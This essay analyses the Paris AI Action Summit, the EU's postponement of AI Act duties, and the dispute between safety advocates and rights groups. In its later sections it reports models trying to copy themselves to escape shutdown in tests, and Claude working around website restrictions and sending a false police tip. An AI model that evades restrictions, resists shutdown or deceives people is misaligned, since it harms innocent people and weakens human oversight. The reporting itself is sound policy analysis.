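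In the week of the summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue for compensation. Amnesty's senior director of research and policy, writing in the Indian news site The Wire, cited the decision as evidence that the EU had turned away from its promise of regulation based on human rights. She also complained that Macron's opening speech never acknowledged the harm AI does to those rights. The directive had not become law, so withdrawing it removed no existing protection, but the EU abandoned this proposal for binding rules while more than a hundred organisations were asking for such rules.

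Brandusescu and Sieber thought governments were ready to replace regulation with voluntary codes and partnerships with industry. A partnership might set technical standards or test new models. The company wants to make a profit and knows far more about its systems than the officials do, so it can end up directing the work. In their view, most talk of safety in Paris was about making AI safe for companies and states, not for the public.

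This criticism is only partly fair to the summit, because a two-day international meeting cannot pass laws, and the commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul were voluntary too. What the EU did next is better evidence for the charge, because the EU does have the power to legislate.

### The EU's retreat from its AI rules

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, public services and policing. These duties, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

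Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council presents the changes as a way to give businesses legal certainty. The delay also had a practical justification, since the technical standards and official guidance that companies need to comply were not ready.

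EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by the European Digital Rights network, Amnesty, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 and others, argues that the Commission should instead have finished the guidance and left the law unchanged. The groups said the new timetable gives companies a perverse incentive to hurry, because a system put on the market before the deadline may escape the full duties unless the company later makes substantial changes to it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so the welfare-scoring systems in the joint letter could run for years before these safeguards apply.

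Lawmakers made other changes that missing standards cannot explain. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though people use it in a high-risk field, no longer has to publish its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. It must still enter the system in a public database, a duty the Commission had wanted to abolish. Lawmakers also moved AI in industrial machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the rules on machine safety. EDRi and its partners doubted that machine-safety rules would cover software that monitors workers or sets their pace.

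Rights groups kept some protections. Public bodies and other users of high-risk systems must still assess the effects on fundamental rights, although industry pressed to drop this requirement. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) lists stricter rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance among the protections that remain, although the consumer group also regretted the delay. The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

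The joint letter had named this harm, and the signatories got a binding rule against it within two years. Several signatories had nonetheless urged lawmakers to reject the whole package. They regarded the harm as severe but said the EU had rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warned that a headline ban should not distract from the weaker safeguards elsewhere. The EU still allows companies to export surveillance tools that it prohibits at home, which the letter had also criticized.

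In February 2025, ARTICLE 19 asked whether the new mood would weaken enforcement of the AI Act, and its concern has proved justified. The summit probably reflected this change rather than caused it, since EU leaders had already called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, three months before the summit.

### From New Delhi to Geneva

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Amnesty had been uneasy about the choice because it had documented mass facial recognition surveillance in Hyderabad and an automated system in the state of Telangana that kept eligible people from receiving welfare.

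Access improved, at least for organisations from outside the West. *Collective Stewardship* (2026), from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), reports that they took part in a way they had not at earlier summits. GNI, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, has some stake in this assessment. According to its *From Delhi to Geneva*, GNI and an Indian university centre brought close to 50 academics and civil-society leaders to Delhi and ran two full days of events there. Some of the progress was therefore the work of civil society, and GNI still asked future hosts for dedicated help with visas and travel.

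Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July 2026 that AI should be firmly anchored in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance as a threat, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

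Swiss officials heard civil society's requests in May 2026, at an online workshop they co-hosted with GNI for more than 65 people from five regions. Every regional group put human rights first, though participants credited the Delhi summit with useful foundations on multilingual AI and wider access to AI resources. Alongside frontier risk, they wanted attention to near-term harms such as biometric surveillance, the taking of communities' data without consent, and data centres' water and energy use. Latin American participants pressed for companies to carry out human rights checks on their own operations and suppliers.

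Their practical requests closely match what went wrong in Paris. They asked Switzerland to pay for civil-society travel and help with visas. They also proposed a public register of every commitment, with a named owner, independent monitoring and the deadlines that the Paris statement lacked. The North American group asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how the organisers use each contribution. That would go further than more invitations, because the hosts would have to explain why they had dropped a proposal such as the report card.

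## The safety advocates' complaint and how it differs

Safety advocates in Paris, like rights groups, asked what had become of earlier promises. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, printed the full draft statement of 30 January and pointed out that the draft had no plan for producing the overdue risk thresholds. Some work on the thresholds was under way at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but the ministers missed their own deadline.

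The companies did better. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, credited Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with new safety commitments before the summit. Mistral, however, had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Wildeford argued that voluntary commitments work only if somebody shames the companies that break them. The hosts were well placed to press Mistral but were promoting it instead. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British security think tank RUSI, adds that the programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks.

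The organisers also gave little space to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had backed at Bletchley Park. Bengio and about 100 other experts had published it in January 2025, with support from some 30 countries, including France. It finds evidence that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also considers whether AI might permanently escape human control, and leaves open whether progress will be slow or extremely fast. In Paris it got a side event in a back room, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Other groups hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats. The summit statement never mentions the report. That was a loss for rights groups too, because the report also covers jobs, the environment and the integrity of information.

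### Bouverot and "science fiction"

Bouverot returned to her press-kit phrase at the opening ceremony, where she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall carried the same message. Ó hÉigeartaigh and others took "science fiction" to mean existential risk. She did not name it in that sentence, but her other remarks suggest they were right. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) that she criticised "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks. Transformer quoted her as saying that there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks.

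Bouverot acknowledged some risks. She had said that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks", according to French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, and in her opening speech she called AI's environmental trajectory unsustainable. But "no evidence" was too strong even in February 2025. Two months earlier, the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server in made-up scenarios where they faced shutdown. She could fairly have said that this happened only in artificial tests and that nobody had shown a model escaping control in ordinary use.

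### What the advocates wanted instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported. Before the summit he had told the news agency AFP that AI systems needed "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, according to The Standard's *AI risks*. He wanted developers to bear the burden of showing, with high confidence, that their systems would never behave in certain forbidden ways.

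Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that the process begun at Bletchley Park had been "guillotined". His institute had sent the organisers an unusually detailed programme. Bello (2025), in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, asked for a session on loss of control, a live demonstration of a dangerous ability such as political persuasion, and a joint test of an advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. Companies would submit their safety frameworks in advance and accept independent verification. Governments would draw red lines around five dangers:

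- AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously
- AI that seeks power
- help with developing weapons
- cyberattacks
- deception

The same document asked France for an independent foundation to support small public-interest models, an idea close to Current AI.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk." He was angriest that it ignored superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He pointed out that company leaders openly admit such systems could end life on Earth. Miotti wanted governments to build on the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but he did not specify measures in his published comments on the draft.

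Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, thanked the French government in a statement on the company's website but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI to have the effect of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. He wrote that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure AI's dangerous abilities.

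Some of this would suit Anthropic. Tighter control of the chip supply chain would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a transparency rule would demand little new work from a company that had published its own safety plan in 2023. Still, Amodei was asking governments to enforce something his company could otherwise abandon. He also disagreed with Tegmark's institute about China. Bello wanted Chinese experts included in the ministerial session and asked Washington for open dialogue with Beijing, while Amodei's first priority was keeping democracies ahead.

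### Who was glad to see existential risk go

The joint letter in Le Monde, in European Civic Forum's English version, calls existential risks "a distraction" from harm that AI already does. Amnesty's research director went further in The Wire, writing that industry was the main source of the "existential doomsday narratives" at the earlier summits and that technology leaders shape such narratives to deflect regulation based on human rights.

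Tasioulas, Cofone and Green (2025), three ethicists writing for Oxford's AI ethics institute, also thought the earlier summits had the wrong emphasis. In *The Paris AI Summit: A Missed Opportunity for Global AI Governance*, they called the move away from existential threats "welcome" and noted that calls for safety rules often come from large companies that would benefit if those rules kept out new competitors. They were disappointed in Paris instead because the leading democracies could not agree on how to regulate AI.

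Wildeford replied that big technology companies generally lobby against regulation. Both claims can be true, since a company may praise rules in general while fighting each one a legislature proposes. But the charge that industry is behind the fear of extinction fits only one of the four people above, since Russell and Tegmark are academics and Miotti is a campaigner.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wanted to keep part of the safety agenda. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) accepted that advanced models create serious new risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation, bias, and chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts. He wanted public institutes to keep testing for these risks. He rejected only loss of control and extinction, which he considered speculative. He was pleased when Britain renamed its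 AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit.

MacCarthy's list shows he had less to celebrate than his title suggests. The missing thresholds were also meant to cover weapons, so he shared the safety advocates' complaint on that subject.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

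They asked of each claimed effect whether it occurs, whether concern about existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if existential risk were a distraction. They concluded that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, the second author, works at Tegmark's institute, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

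The experimental evidence points the same way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about existential threats, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which worried people more than existential threats did throughout. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment did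 not reproduce that drop.

Safety advocates even have some reason to talk more about the present. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

However, the rights groups' complaint was mostly about governments. A reader can worry about two issues at once more easily than a summit can negotiate about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues defended Bletchley Park's focus by comparing it to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison is reasonable, but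 it implies that summits have to choose between issues.

Safety advocates concede this too when they ask for separate meetings. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a summit that tried to cover extreme risk, growth, inclusion and social harm would get weak results on all of them. Bello proposed two tracks for future summits, one for general-purpose AI and its main developers and the other for the public interest.

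### What happened when existential risk receded

If existential risk had been crowding out present harms, a summit that dropped existential risk should have had more to offer on those harms. Paris did in some areas. Milmo (2025) reported in the Guardian article *‘Engine of inequality’* that inequality and the environment came up in the opening exchanges. Christy Hoffman, head of the global union federation UNI, prepared a first-day talk warning about AI's effects on workers. The observatories on energy and jobs came out of the same change of agenda.

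Beyond the environment and work, there is little sign that the summit made more room for AI-ethics concerns. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose chief concern is frontier risk, also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". Much of the space went to business, and Axios (2025) compared the event to a conference for start-ups.

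This is weak evidence against the distraction argument, because much else had changed since Seoul. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and repealed his predecessor's order on testing powerful models. If the reports of American objections to the statement are right, the United States was trying to keep mentions of both a frontier risk and a present harm out of it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had also just released a powerful model that it had reportedly built for a fraction of the usual cost. "The whole world is playing catch-up," the head of Hugging Face told Roose. A government that has just learned it might catch up has a motive to neglect every kind of risk. But neither Trump nor DeepSeek can explain France's original decision, because the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had already described it by July 2024.

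The summit undermines the idea that talk of extinction was the main obstacle to action on present harms, because governments largely stopped talking about extinction and still did little about discrimination or surveillance. Present harms might have received even less attention in Paris if extinction had stayed on the programme, but nobody can know.

Amnesty's research director argued that powerful actors shaped the discussion in both periods, first industry with doomsday stories and then states with talk of sovereignty and investment. Roose's reporting gives her argument some support. He thought AI companies had begun to realise that fear of being killed by AI makes policymakers harder to excite about its progress.

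Her explanation fits Paris better than the distraction argument does, but it weakens the case for attacking the focus on existential risk. If governments and companies can avoid binding rules whichever story they tell, rights groups gain little by getting one story off the agenda. She also treats industry as more united than it was, since the head of one leading company left Paris complaining that governments had neglected the risks.

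### The survey of 44 organisations

The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique tried to identify civil society's own priorities for AI governance. On 11 February, 61 participants at an official side event proposed remedies for governance gaps, which the organisers condensed into 15 priorities and then into ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations ranked the ten, with 10 points for a first place, 9 for a second, and so on. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) reports the average scores.

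| Priority | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines for certain "high-risk or uncontrollable" systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
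| Regular independent scientific reports on AI | 4.21 |
| Large "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level summits | 3.16 |

Red lines, audits and crisis plans lead the table, and sustainability, equity and labour share ninth place, but the wording of the items makes it doubtful that this is a victory for the safety advocates. The winning item is about "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations". An organisation that wanted to ban facial recognition could put it first, and so could one that feared a rogue superintelligence. The audits in second place would cover bias as well as safety commitments. Sustainability, equity and labour, by contrast, were combined into a single item, which was the only option for a group that cared only about data centres' water use.

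The sample is also small and hard to describe. Respondents were anonymous and identified themselves as belonging to civil society, think tanks or universities. The organisers recruited them through their own networks and professional channels, so the result depends partly on whom they knew. The organisers had ties to both groups of critics. Renaissance Numérique had signed the Le Monde letter, as had Avaaz and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which helped run the side event. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, the survey's first author, contributed analysis to Wildeford's criticism of the summit from the safety side.

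The scores are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. If every organisation had ranked all ten items, the averages would add up to 55. They add up to about 48.8, so some respondents must have left items out, and an item low in the table may have lost points because respondents stopped ranking before they reached it. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was modest and called the ranking a starting point. The ranking is reasonable evidence that these organisations wanted enforceable rules, but it is not enough to establish whether they feared present harms or frontier risk more.

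*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, also found no clear leading concern among experts. It asked 272 specialists to pick the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent.

### From "no evidence" to a call for human control

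Russell returned to Paris in February 2026 and said that AI systems' behaviour and test results were giving off "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). He worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaping human control or plotting to. In July Bengio told UN News (2026) that evidence of deceptive behaviour was growing and that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause a catastrophe.

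By October there was evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that in one case a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

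Given these incidents, it is untenable to claim that there is "no evidence" of models acting outside their instructions. The incidents do not refute MacCarthy, who doubted that such systems could threaten humanity. A model that gets round a website's restrictions is a long way from one that nobody can switch off, and the dispute still centres on how quickly the first kind of failure could lead to the second. The false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, so it would also concern a rights group that has never worried about extinction.

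On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Under his plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

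The head of a major government was now treating as urgent a concern that Bouverot had associated with science fiction 21 months earlier. Whether the compact would help the people in the Le Monde letter depends on which systems it covers. Human oversight and independent checks could protect a benefit claimant from a faulty scoring system, but only if governments apply them to ordinary software as well as to the most advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now he is not proposing new binding rules for companies.
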